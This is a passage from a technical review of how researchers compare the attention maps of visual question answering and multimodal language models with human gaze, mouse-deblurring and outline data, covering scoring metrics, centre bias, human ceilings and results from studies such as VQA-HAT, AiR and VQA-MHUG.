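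Each of these controls lowers the score of a model that correctly finds evidence in the middle of the image, as well as that of a model that always looks there. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that shuffled AUC penalises a model for including the centre bias that people have. It is therefore sensible to report both the raw and the corrected score.

Annotated regions can have a centre bias too, and neither AUROC over patches nor the attention ratio corrects for it. Researchers can check for its effect by scoring a central blob, or a human map from a different image, in the same way. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, such mismatched human maps still reached an AUC of 0.68.

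### Blur and grid resolution

Eye trackers record points, and researchers usually blur these into a heatmap. Bylinskii and colleagues used a blur of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their setup. This roughly matches the area a person sees sharply and allows for tracker error. A blocky model map can match such a heatmap less closely than a smooth model map does, even if both peak in the right place.

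Christian and colleagues blurred their models' maps by eleven different amounts, including none. At the best setting for each model, agreement was 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human ceiling higher than without blurring. The ranking of the models did not change, but a difference of that size between two papers could arise simply because one team blurred its maps and the other didn't.

How researchers prepare the map can also reverse a ranking. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) tests models that predict where people look. It prepares a different map from each model for each metric, then scores all the maps with Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves rather than their ranks. DeepGaze II scored 0.81 with the map prepared for correlation and 0.54 with the map prepared for AUC. Another model, SalGAN, scored higher than DeepGaze II (0.75 to 0.73) when both used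 maps prepared for NSS, but lower (0.76 to 0.81) when both used maps prepared for correlation.

Models also differ in the resolution of their grids. Christian and colleagues enlarged maps from Qwen3.5 9B (8 by 8 cells) and Molmo 7B-D (28 by 28 cells) to 256 by 256 pixels. An enlarged 8-by-8 map has 65,536 pixels but only 64 measurements, so treating the pixels as independent observations would make almost any correlation statistically significant. The researchers avoided this by running their tests across images and participants. The coarser map still cannot follow a small object as closely as the finer one, so part of a difference in score may come from the grid.

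### Ties in sparse maps

Many maps contain large areas with the same value. If someone sharpens only a small part of a blurred photograph, the rest of their map is zero, and a rank correlation needs a rule for ordering those zeros. Das and colleagues ordered tied patches randomly by adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the human maps, and averaged the results of three trials.

Ordering tied patches at random lowers the score. If a person left 80% of the patches untouched and a model with no ties ranked the other 20% perfectly, the correlation would be about 0.49. It would be about 0.70 if the tied patches all received their average rank, which is the usual alternative. Neither score can reach 1, because the person's data give no order for the untouched patches that the model could match.

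AUROC has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues' formula counts a pair only if the evidence patch is strictly brighter, so a tie adds nothing, whereas the usual convention counts it as half a pair. If a model put all its attention on patch 3 of the example, patch 3 would be brighter in all seven of its pairs and patch 6 would tie in all seven of its own. The score would be 7/14 = 0.50 by the strict formula and 10.5/14 = 0.75 by the usual one. A uniform map would score 0 by the strict formula and 0.50 by the usual one.

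In the pointing game, ties for the maximum value can favour coarse maps. The software library Quantus counts a hit if *any* pixel with the maximum value lies in the region. When a 14-by-14 attention map is enlarged without smoothing, its brightest patch becomes a block of hundreds of tied pixels, and only one of them has to lie in the region. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that drawing one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score an image in large segments. The leading methods also moved closer together when the paper averaged every map over the same cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

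Some maps have no peak. The method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) produces masks that are either on or off at each pixel. To get a peak for the pointing game, the paper adds together masks of four sizes and blurs the sum. The peak's location then depends partly on the chosen sizes and blur.

### Box size

Accuracy in the pointing game means little without the sizes of the regions, because large regions are easier to hit by chance. A point placed at random lands in a box that covers half the image half the time. *There and Back Again* (2020) therefore gives separate results for a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than 25% of the image and at least one other class of object is present. The paper also counts a peak within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, which makes the target almost six times as large for a square object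 20 pixels wide, but only about a third larger for one 200 pixels wide.

Small boxes distort the other scores. If a box covers a quarter of one patch and the map can select only whole patches, the pixel-level IoU can't exceed 0.25. Liu and colleagues score whole patches, and count a patch as evidence if any part of it overlaps the annotated box. A tiny box where four patches meet then makes all four count as evidence, and a model that attends only to the patch containing most of the answer gets a lower score because it misses the other three.

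The attention ratio compares boxes of the same size to adjust for size, but its maximum still depends on how large the box is. A box that covers the whole image always has a ratio of 1, while a one-patch box on the 3-by-3 grid can reach 9. A few small boxes with very high ratios can therefore dominate an average over many questions.

The position of the evidence also affects the ratio. Patches 3 and 6 in the example are both evidence. If all the attention were on patch 3, the ratio would be 6, because only one of the six possible boxes includes that patch. If it were all on patch 6, which is in two of the boxes, the ratio would be 3.

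### Choosing the head or layer by its score

The best score among a model's many maps is partly luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Molmo 7B-D has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which gives 784 candidate maps. If every head had the same true agreement with gaze, and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would still be about 0.03 above the true value.

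Choosing an attention head and scoring it on the same images can inflate the agreement score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the head on some images and scoring it on others. Christian and colleagues divided their 200 images into five groups, chose the best head on four groups and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every group. In each of the two models that needed a choice of head, the same head was chosen in all five rounds. They estimated that choosing and scoring on the same images would have raised the correlation by no more than 0.003. The risk of inflation is greater with fewer images or with heads that have more similar scores.

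The layers that Liu and colleagues chose scored much higher than the rest. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average AUROC was 84.0% for all 32 layers and 92.1% for the four they selected. In Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding averages were 65.4% and 80.3%. Differences this large over 100 questions are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the 100 questions came from TextVQA, one of the four datasets on which the team later tested its method, so the other three provide a cleaner test.

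Scoring the chosen head on separate test images removes the luck in choosing it, but a model with more heads still has more chances to contain one that scores well. In the study by Christian and colleagues, two models had a single map each, and the other two were represented by the best of 32 heads. The single-map models agreed more with gaze despite this disadvantage, so head selection cannot explain their lead.

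### The human ceiling

People don't all look at exactly the same places, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a model. Researchers therefore use the same metric to score people against each other. They call the result the human ceiling and report the model's score as a percentage of it.

Das and colleagues collected three human maps for each question in their validation set and found a mean rank correlation of 0.623 between them. Christian and colleagues correlated the gaze of every pair of participants who had done the same task. The correlations averaged 0.272 when people said what someone in the picture was attending to and 0.248 when they described the scene. If agreement between people is treated as the ceiling, a model with a correlation of 0.25 would reach about 40% of the ceiling in the first study and about 92% of the higher ceiling in the second. The ceilings differ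 partly because people in the first study deliberately sharpened the parts of the image that a question required, while gaze wanders a good deal. Raw correlations from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and the percentages are only roughly comparable.

Before dividing a model's AUC by the ceiling, researchers should subtract the chance score of 0.5 from both, as Christian and colleagues do. Bylinskii and colleagues estimate that even a map from infinitely many observers would have an AUC of only 0.92. A model that scores 0.70 has therefore covered 0.20/0.42, or 48%, of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Dividing 0.70 by 0.92 would overstate the model's performance at 76%.

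The ceiling also depends on whether it comes from individuals or from groups. One person's map combines a pattern that most viewers share with glances that are peculiar to that person. A comparison of two individuals includes the peculiarities of both, which lower the correlation. In an average over many people the peculiarities largely cancel out, and the shared pattern remains. If two individuals correlate at r and their peculiarities are unrelated, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

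rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.27 and 13 people in each group, this gives 3.51/4.24 = 0.83. The effect is strong in Christian and colleagues' data, where the group-average maps for the two *different* tasks correlated at 0.658, far above the 0.272 for two individuals doing the same task.

The ceiling therefore has to match the human data the model is scored against. In their main analysis, Christian and colleagues scored their models against individual participants and used a ceiling based on agreement between pairs of participants. For five other metrics, they scored the models against average heatmaps and used a ceiling based on agreement between random halves of the group. Scoring a model against the group average and dividing by the ceiling from pairs would make it look far more human than it is.

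Despite its name, the ceiling from pairs can be exceeded, because a model's map need not contain any one person's peculiarities. A map that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each individual's map at √r, where r is the ceiling. When r is 0.27, √r is 0.52, almost twice the ceiling. A model at 100% of the ceiling predicts a person's gaze about as well as one other person's gaze does, which is a low standard on some metrics. When Bylinskii and colleagues measured how far each map overlapped with the group's heatmap, one person's map scored 0.38, lower than the fixed central blob at 0.45.

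## Did the first visual question answering models look where people looked?

Researchers built the models described here between about 2015 and 2020, and most picked an answer from a fixed list of common ones instead of writing it. Multimodal language models have since replaced them, so the older models' scores are no guide to current systems. The data on where people looked remain useful because they don't depend on any model.

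In the first comparison, the models' maps matched human attention less closely than a map made without using the question did. Later comparisons found higher agreement, but by then researchers had changed both the models and the way they recorded human attention, so the rise can't be read as steady progress.

### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Das and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a blurred photograph with a question. Each time people dragged the mouse over an area, it became a little sharper. The initial blur was light enough for them to get a rough sense of the scene and decide where to start.

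The team tried three versions of the task. In the first, people saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer. They often stopped sharpening too early. For example, someone asked to count the players in a picture of three might sharpen an area with two of them and answer "2". In the second version, people also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer the question. The third version added the original, sharp photograph, so people had to imagine what someone who had never seen it would need. The researchers thought this was counterintuitive.

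To choose between the versions, the team showed the partly sharpened images to a second group of people and asked them the questions.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image, no answer | 75.2% |
| Blurred image and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, original image and answer | 71.2% |
| (Second group saw the original image) | 80.0% |

People scored 78.7% with the second version, within 1.3 points of their score with the original photograph, so its sharpened areas and the blurred remainder together held nearly everything they needed. But the comparison has no score for a fully blurred image, so some of the 78.7% could come from guessing or from what people could make out through the blur.

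Das and colleagues used the second version for the full dataset, VQA-HAT. About 800 people produced its maps, which cover 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. A participant who already knows that there are three players is marking what another person would need to see rather than searching for an answer, and because the marketplace pays by the task, she has a reason to mark it quickly. The maps are therefore somewhere between a record of attention and an annotated evidence region.

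### Beaten by a map that ignored the question

Das and colleagues tested two models on the validation questions. The stacked attention network had two attention layers. The hierarchical co-attention network, which led the public VQA competition at the time, produced three maps, based on the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. For comparison, they added a saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It received the photograph but not the question. The table gives each map's rank correlation with the human maps, first for all questions and then for a reduced set that the team made to remove centre bias.

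| Map | All questions | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

On the full set, the saliency model scored almost twice as high as the best VQA model, largely because both its maps and the human maps favored the center of the picture. Its maps had a correlation of 0.877 with an artificial map that highlights the center, and the human maps had a correlation of 0.458. Using that same central map for every photograph would therefore also have beaten every VQA model. Das and colleagues suggest that the human maps favored the center partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about prominent objects, which are often central.

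When the team dropped every human map that correlated positively with the central map, the order reversed, and all four VQA maps scored higher than the saliency model. This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection guaranteed that a central map could not score above zero, and the saliency maps were nearly central. Partial correlation is a gentler correction. Applying its formula to the average figures gives the saliency model a clearly positive score of about 0.22, though this is only approximate because the averages cover many images.

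The VQA models also lost most of their agreement on the reduced set. The stacked attention network fell from 0.249 to 0.038, so much of its original score probably came from the middle of the picture too. The standard errors rose from 0.004 to about 0.011, which is consistent with only about an eighth of the data remaining. At most, the reduced set supports the conclusion that the best model's attention followed the question slightly when the evidence was away from the centre.

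Das and colleagues also noticed that the more accurate model agreed slightly better with people. The co-attention network answered 62.1% of questions correctly and the stacked attention network 58.9%. They left this pattern for later work to check. Two models and a difference in correlation of 0.015 are weak evidence for it.

A model can attend to the relevant evidence and still have a low correlation with human attention. If it attends equally to a cat and the sofa beneath it, it has what it needs to name the animal, but attending to the sofa lowers its rank correlation. Comparing the model's attention with the smallest sufficient region, one in which every part is necessary, could avoid this problem. However, Das and colleagues argue that no such region can be defined in terms of pixels, because people would still recognise the cat if random pixels of it were blacked out. They left open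 which larger, more meaningful units would work instead.

### Maps from a model without attention

In the same year, *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) compared the VQA-HAT maps with a model that had no attention step. The model compressed the whole photograph into one vector, combined this with a vector for the question, and chose an answer. It produced no attention map, so the researchers had to estimate which parts of the image mattered.

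They used two methods, occlusion and guided backpropagation. For occlusion, they divided the photograph into a 16-by-16 grid, covered one cell at a time with a grey patch, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient of that probability back through the network to the pixels, blocking negative values to give a sharper picture. The occlusion maps had a rank correlation of 0.173 with the human maps, and the guided backpropagation maps 0.292. *Grad-CAM* later reported 0.136 for its own method on the same model and the same number of questions.

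One model thus produced three different levels of agreement with people, and the highest was above the 0.264 of the best attention map. That gap is more likely due to what guided backpropagation responds to than to attention steps making models less like people. *Grad-CAM* shows that guided backpropagation picks out fine detail and gives nearly the same map whichever output it is supposed to explain. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are hard to tell apart. People looking for an answer also spend time on detailed objects, so a guided backpropagation map could agree with a human one even if the model didn't use those objects for its answer.

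Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. For an image classifier, the researchers compared several kinds of map with the effect of masking patches of the image. Grad-CAM tracked the effect of masking better than guided backpropagation did (rank correlations of 0.254 and 0.168), although it agreed less with people in the VQA test. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

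Occlusion also has weaknesses. A single cell covers 1/256 of the photograph, so hiding it rarely removes a whole object, and the model can often rely on the rest. Goyal and colleagues also took the absolute value of each effect before comparing the maps with people's, so a cell counted as important even if covering it raised the probability of the answer.

A gradient map also depends on which answer it is computed for. *Grad-CAM* examined a model that was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant. VQA-HAT has human maps only for the correct answer. When a model answers wrongly, the map for its answer may differ from the human map because the answers differ, even if the map accurately describes the model.

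### Regions drawn to justify an answer

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, wanted a reference that excluded regions people looked at only while searching for the evidence. They refer to VQA-HAT as human gaze, although its participants used a mouse, and object that people sometimes look at things that don't explain their answer. Someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings before finding it. For their own dataset, VQA-X, annotators saw the whole photograph, the question and the answer, and outlined the objects or regions that most prominently justified the answer. The dataset has 6,000 of these drawings, three for each image.

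The questions also differ from those in VQA-HAT. Park and colleagues wanted questions whose answers people could explain, so they favoured ones that earlier annotators had judged too hard for a child under nine. They avoided questions such as what colour a banana is, because there is little to say beyond the colour itself. They also included pairs of similar photographs in which the same question has different answers, such as calm water in one and waves in the other. With these pairs, a model can't find the right evidence just by learning where the evidence for that kind of question usually lies.

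Park and colleagues show two examples in which the drawn regions look more precise than the VQA-HAT maps, with less irrelevant background. They did not measure this difference across the datasets, which have few questions in common.

Their model produced two attention maps and used the first to choose an answer. It then took that answer as an additional input and produced the second map, which guided a written justification such as "because there are waves and foam". The training data included people's written justifications but no regions drawn by people.

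| Map | Rank correlation with VQA-X | Rank correlation with VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the answer | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Used to write the justification | 0.342 | 0.396 |

The second map agreed better with both kinds of human data. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to explain in words improves pointing. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the model made the second map after it had answered, so the map played no part in choosing the answer. The second map may also have agreed better partly because the answer was one of its inputs, and the human participants in both datasets had the answer too.

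The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Park and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much weight must be moved, and how far, to turn one map into another. On VQA-X, it fell only from 2.77 for the first map to 2.64 for the second, compared with 3.60 for a uniform map. The second map therefore ranked the regions much better than the first, but its weight was only slightly closer to the drawings.

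### Gaze through the steps of a question

The early studies used one map for each question, but some questions require several objects in turn. To answer "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", a person has to find the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, built a framework called AiR to score attention at each of these steps. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who devised the region-based attribution method.)

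The questions came from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each photograph with their attributes and relationships. Each question was translated into a sequence of operations, such as *select* (find the jeans), *relate* (connect the girl to the bag) and *query* (report an attribute, such as a colour). Each operation has one or more boxes around the relevant objects. The score for a box, AiR-E, is normalised scanpath saliency calculated with the box's pixels in place of a person's fixations. If an operation needs only one of the objects, it takes the score of the best box. If it needs several groups of objects, it takes the average across the groups. For example, if the girl's box scored 2.0 and the bag's 0.5, an operation that required both would score 1.25, and one that either could satisfy would score 2.0.

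When a question mentions something absent, as in "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" with the answer "no", there is nothing to draw a box around. Chen and colleagues instead use up to 20 boxes around objects that often appear alongside the missing one. Taking the best score from so many boxes makes a high score easier to get.

The human data came from 20 people who wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. They read a question, looked at the photograph for three seconds, and then answered. Unlike the participants in VQA-HAT, they did not know the answer while they looked. The 1,422 questions were deliberately difficult, and the relevant objects never covered more than 4% of the image. On average, people answered 77.6% of the questions correctly. 934 of the questions received both correct and incorrect answers, so Chen and colleagues could make separate maps for people who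 were right and people who were wrong.

The table compares these maps with two kinds of model attention for four of the operations. *Spatial* attention assigns weights to the squares of a grid. *Object-based* attention assigns them to boxes that a separate detection program has drawn around likely objects. A score of 0 is the average for the whole map.

| Operation | People, correct | People, incorrect | Model, object-based | Model, spatial |
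|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

People who answered correctly had looked more at the relevant objects. In one example, those who got the question about the bag wrong had looked at a conspicuous skirt instead. The true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Most answers were correct, so the maps for incorrect answers combine fewer people's gaze and are patchier, which raises their standard deviation and lowers the score. These maps also come only from questions that someone got wrong, where the evidence may have been harder to find.

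Spatial attention barely favoured the relevant objects, which agrees with the low correlations in VQA-HAT. Object-based attention did far better, but partly because of the detector. The detector divides the photograph into objects first, so the model can't put its weight on a region containing half a chair and a strip of wall, and these boxes naturally fit a metric that scores boxes.

High attention scores didn't always come with correct answers. Object-based attention scored highest on the *query* operation, but the model did worst there, giving the correct answer an average probability of 0.29. People got 63% of these questions right. Chen and colleagues think the model found the object but failed to recognise its attributes. Across questions, the correlation between attention score and correctness was at most 0.33, both for people and for object-based attention, so attention accounted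 for no more than about 11% of the variation in correctness.

The timing of people's gaze also followed the steps. In the first second, people looked near the centre and took in the scene. In the next second, they moved towards the objects in the early steps, and in the last second, those who answered correctly shifted to the objects in the later ones. Chen and colleagues tested three models that attend to an image several times before answering. In all three, attention skipped this progression and went almost directly to the objects needed for the third or fourth step.

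For 299 photographs with at least two questions each, the gaze maps for different questions about the same photograph had a surprisingly high rank correlation of 0.709. The correlation was 0.678 in the first second and fell to 0.439 in the third, as the question influenced gaze more. Much of where people look during VQA thus depends on the photograph rather than the question. A model could agree well with gaze by learning which objects people usually notice.

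Chen and colleagues then used the steps to train models. Their first method, AiR-M, taught a model to predict each operation and attend to the boxes for that step. One model's accuracy on a GQA test set rose from 51.3% to 53.5%, and two others improved by 1.0 and 3.2 points. Training the first model on the boxes alone lowered its accuracy to 50.3%, and training it on the operations alone lowered it to 50.0%, so the gain required both. The second method, AiR-C, also penalised attention to irrelevant objects that other questions about the same photograph often mentioned. It reached 53.7% on the same test set, compared with 53.0% for training on relevant objects alone. On a second GQA test set the difference was only 0.3 points. Neither method used the gaze recordings as a target, and the relevant boxes came from GQA's annotations.

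The clearest evidence that attention affected these models' accuracy came from replacing it. When the researchers replaced a trained model's attention with random attention, its accuracy fell by 7.4%, and when they replaced it with the annotated regions, its accuracy rose by 8.0%. Even if these are percentage points, about four in ten answers would still be wrong with attention on the annotated regions. Some correct answers also came with poor attention. For example, a model asked about a boy's glasses attended to other boys who weren't wearing any and gave the right answer by coincidence.

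### Reading the question

A VQA model also weights the words of the question, but for several years researchers had no human record to compare those weights with. Goyal and colleagues compared words by part of speech instead. They removed one word at a time and found that question words such as "what" and "how" were the most likely to have the largest effect on the model's output, followed by adjectives and nouns.

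In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) used a desktop eye tracker to record where 49 people looked, first on the question and then on the photograph, with no time limit on either. The dataset covers 3,990 questions, each with recordings from three people. The team chose questions that two VQA models struggled with and people found easy. To check the gaze maps, they hid everything outside them in 300 photographs and tested two new participants. These participants answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the full photographs.

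Sood and colleagues compared the gaze data with five models that had done well in the annual VQA competition between 2017 and 2020. They trained each model twelve times and averaged the results of the best nine runs. "Regions" and "grid" in the table refer to object-based and spatial versions of the same model.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
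| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| MCAN, grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 |

Among the four models that used object regions, the more accurate ones matched people's attention on the image more closely. But the most accurate model overall, the grid version of MCAN, matched it least. Its correlation with the gaze data was 0.509, not far above the 0.473 for a fixed central spot. The true difference may be even smaller, because Sood and colleagues compared the spot with individual participants and the models with averages of three participants, which contain less noise.

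They then used a regression to estimate how each model's chance of answering a question correctly related to its agreement with people on the question text and on the image. Higher agreement on the text predicted better accuracy for all five models. Agreement on the image predicted accuracy for only three: BAN, Pythia and the grid version of MCAN. The result for Pythia was borderline, with a t-value of 1.83, which passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

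The grid version of MCAN had the least human-like image attention overall, and its accuracy also depended most clearly on image agreement from question to question. These findings are compatible because a model can use an unusual strategy and still do better on questions where that strategy leads it to the regions people look at. This pattern within one model cannot be seen in an average across models, and it does not show which model is best.

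Sood and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that making models' attention to the question text more like people's would improve the models' accuracy. Some questions may be clearer than others, which could lead people and models to focus on the same words and also make the models more likely to answer correctly, without one causing the other. The two MCAN models were the most accurate, yet had almost no agreement with people on the text. Testing the claim would require changing a model's text attention and seeing whether its answers improved.

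### What a mouse, an eye tracker and an outline record

The studies recorded human attention in three ways. Sood and colleagues compared their gaze data with two mouse datasets, using the photographs that theirs shared with each. AiR's gaze dataset had no photographs in common with theirs, so they showed 195 of its photographs and questions to their own participants.

| Compared with VQA-MHUG gaze | How people made the maps | Rank correlation |
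|---|---|---|
| Other VQA-MHUG participants | Gaze, answering questions | 0.769 |
| AiR | Gaze, answering questions | 0.710 |
| SALICON | Mouse, free viewing | 0.634 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse, answering questions | 0.612 |

Gaze maps from two groups of people using different eye trackers, one in a headset and one at a desk, agreed better with each other than gaze maps did with mouse-deblurring maps. Some of the difference may come from the large untouched areas in the mouse maps, which lower a rank correlation however good the rest of the map is. More surprisingly, SALICON participants had no question to answer, yet their maps were at least as close to gaze during VQA as the VQA-HAT maps were. This fits the AiR finding that gaze depends heavily on the photograph itself.

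Eye tracking records the search, including its start near the centre of the image, wrong turns and glances at conspicuous objects. Deblurring is slower and more deliberate, and in VQA-HAT it also depended on knowing the answer. Drawn outlines omit the search and record a judgement about what justifies the answer. For the question about the number of players, an eye tracker would probably record the three players and the places where people checked for a fourth. A VQA-HAT participant would sharpen the three players and some of the grass around them. A VQA-X annotator would outline only the players, omitting the check for a fourth even though it is part of counting correctly.

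All three methods can miss information that people take in without looking directly at it. A blue sky is visible through a blur, so someone asked whether the day is cloudy might not sharpen it. Sood and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mouse data exaggerated some areas and missed relevant background. An eye tracker records only the point of gaze, so it misses what a person notices beside that point. A model that attends to the sky could therefore score low against a mouse map or a gaze map even though the sky is the evidence. It could score high against an outline if the annotator thought to draw around the sky.

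## Do multimodal language models look where people look?

Published correlations between model attention maps and human attention range from about −0.20 to 0.73. The studies tested different models, but they also made the maps differently, gave people different tasks and scored agreement differently. These differences in method can explain much of the variation in results.

### A negative correlation on VQA-HAT

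Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, tested two multimodal language models on VQA-HAT, the dataset in which people sharpened the parts of a blurred photograph they needed to answer a question. LLaVA-1.5 had a rank correlation of −0.201 with the human maps and an IoU of 0.010. LLaVA-OneVision scored −0.195 and 0.012. The stacked attention network of 2015 had a correlation of 0.249 on the same dataset, so the newer models seem to match the human maps less closely.

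However, Xing and colleagues did not use attention weights. They made an attribution map in two steps, beginning with the words of the answer. Many words in a sentence follow from grammar, so the method looks for those that depend on the picture. For each token aₜ it compares the probability given the photograph with the probability given a fully blurred copy:

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | photograph) − log P(aₜ | blurred copy)

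Suppose a model answers "The surface is clay", and blurring lowers the probability of "clay" from 0.80 to 0.10 and that of "is" from 0.99 to 0.98. The log-ratios are 2.08 and 0.01, so the method keeps "clay" and ignores "is". The score, f, is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

The second step searches for the region that most affects f. It adjusts a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, to minimise

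f(I⊙M + B⊙(1−M)) − f(I⊙(1−M) + B⊙M) + penalties

I is the photograph, B is the blurred copy, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. A pixel stays sharp where M is 1 and becomes blurred where M is 0. The first term favours a mask that makes "clay" improbable by blurring the evidence. The second favours a mask that makes "clay" probable again when it is reversed, so that only the previously blurred area is sharp. The penalties increase with ragged edges and with every blurred pixel, so the search tends to settle on a small region.

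This sparseness could easily produce an IoU near 0.01. Suppose the model's map marks 1% of a photograph and people sharpened 20% of it. Even if the marked area lies entirely inside the human region, the IoU is 0.05. If the two are unrelated, they overlap in about 0.2% of the photograph and together cover 20.8%, so the IoU is 0.0096. These figures are only illustrative because Xing and colleagues used a graded version of IoU, but a score of 0.01 reflects the size of the marked region more than its position.

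Sparseness explains the correlation less easily. In the same example, with tied pixels given their average rank, an unrelated map would have a correlation of about 0, and a map that missed the human region completely would have about −0.05. For the correlation to reach −0.20 on the average question, the map would have to mark about 14% of the photograph, all of it in places people had left blurred.

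The negative scores must therefore have another source. They may come from the faint values outside the marked region. A rank correlation depends on the order of these values as much as on that of the bright pixels, although the search does little to make their order meaningful. If they were slightly higher near the edges of the picture, they would correlate negatively with human maps, which tend to be brighter near the centre. Alternatively, Xing and colleagues may not have reversed the mask before scoring it. This step is necessary because important pixels have *low* values of M, but the paper does not describe it. This explanation is less likely, though, because an unreversed mask would be close to 1 almost everywhere and should have had a much higher IoU than 0.01.

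The method also has little to find when an answer hardly depends on the picture, so its map may be close to arbitrary. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and removed such questions from their main tests, but they do not report removing them from VQA-HAT. On a quarter of the questions in one of their other datasets, blurring the picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%.

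The same kind of model can give a different result when the map is made differently. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) multiplies attention weights by their gradients, gives more influence to the heads and layers with the strongest gradients, and combines the maps for all the words in an answer. Shen reports a rank correlation on VQA-HAT more than 46% higher than earlier methods. Such a percentage makes sense only if the best earlier correlation was positive, so multimodal language models do not inevitably produce negative correlations on this dataset.

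Xing and colleagues argue that a model's focus need not resemble human attention, and they treat the comparison as a side question. Their result is good evidence that the small regions their search finds differ from the regions people sharpen. It is much weaker evidence about the models' attention, which they did not measure.

### Describing the same photographs

Christian and colleagues did measure attention, but in models that wrote captions instead of answering questions. All 200 of their photographs showed at least one person. Of the 49 participants, 22 described the whole scene (the Describe task) and 27 said what someone in it was paying attention to (the Social task).

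The researchers trained four small captioning models on both tasks. Each model paired an encoder, which processes the image, with a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder was either a transformer, as in today's language models, or an LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary of the caption as it writes each word. The researchers also tested two much larger models trained by other groups, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

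The table shows each map's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the human ceiling. In the corrected columns, partial correlation removes centre bias from both the model's score and the ceiling.

| Map | Describe, raw | Describe, corrected | Social, raw | Social, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
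| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |
| Centre map | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |

Molmo reaches 94% on the Describe task, but so does the centre map, which is made from gaze on other photographs and so contains no information about the one it is scored on. On the corrected scores, which are more informative, Molmo still reaches 89% of the ceiling, so most of its agreement with people comes from the content of each photograph. Qwen falls from 66% to 32%, losing about half of its apparent resemblance to people.

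The correction also changes how Molmo compares with the small models. On raw scores, the convolutional LSTM model, which has about 63 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), roughly equals Molmo, which has 7 billion. After the correction, Molmo is well ahead on the Describe task and moderately ahead on the Social task.

Because individuals agree so little with one another, Molmo's 94% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.234 with one person's gaze.

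Molmo's agreement with people may also come partly from a tendency to highlight edges. Its maps had a correlation of 0.46 with a map of the edges in each photograph, the highest of any model. People look at detailed areas too, and the edge map alone reached 66% of the corrected ceiling on the Describe task. Molmo reached 89%, so edges are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the Social task, every model, including Molmo, matched where viewers looked less closely than a map made only from annotators' outlines of the people in the photographs.

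Among the small models, the decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in agreement and the encoder for 9%. The LSTM decoder scored higher than the transformer decoder with either encoder. The lowest scores came from a vision transformer with a transformer decoder, the combination closest to most multimodal language models. Molmo's score shows that this kind of architecture doesn't prevent high agreement. Christian and colleagues caution that their two decoders differ in depth and size, so the attention mechanism may not be the cause of the difference in scores.

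Xing and colleagues found that the image encoder affected the focus maps significantly and the size of the language model did not. This seems to contradict Christian and colleagues' conclusion, but both results could be right, because Xing and colleagues compared larger and smaller transformers, whereas Christian and colleagues compared a transformer with a different kind of decoder.

### Where people look and how sharply they focus

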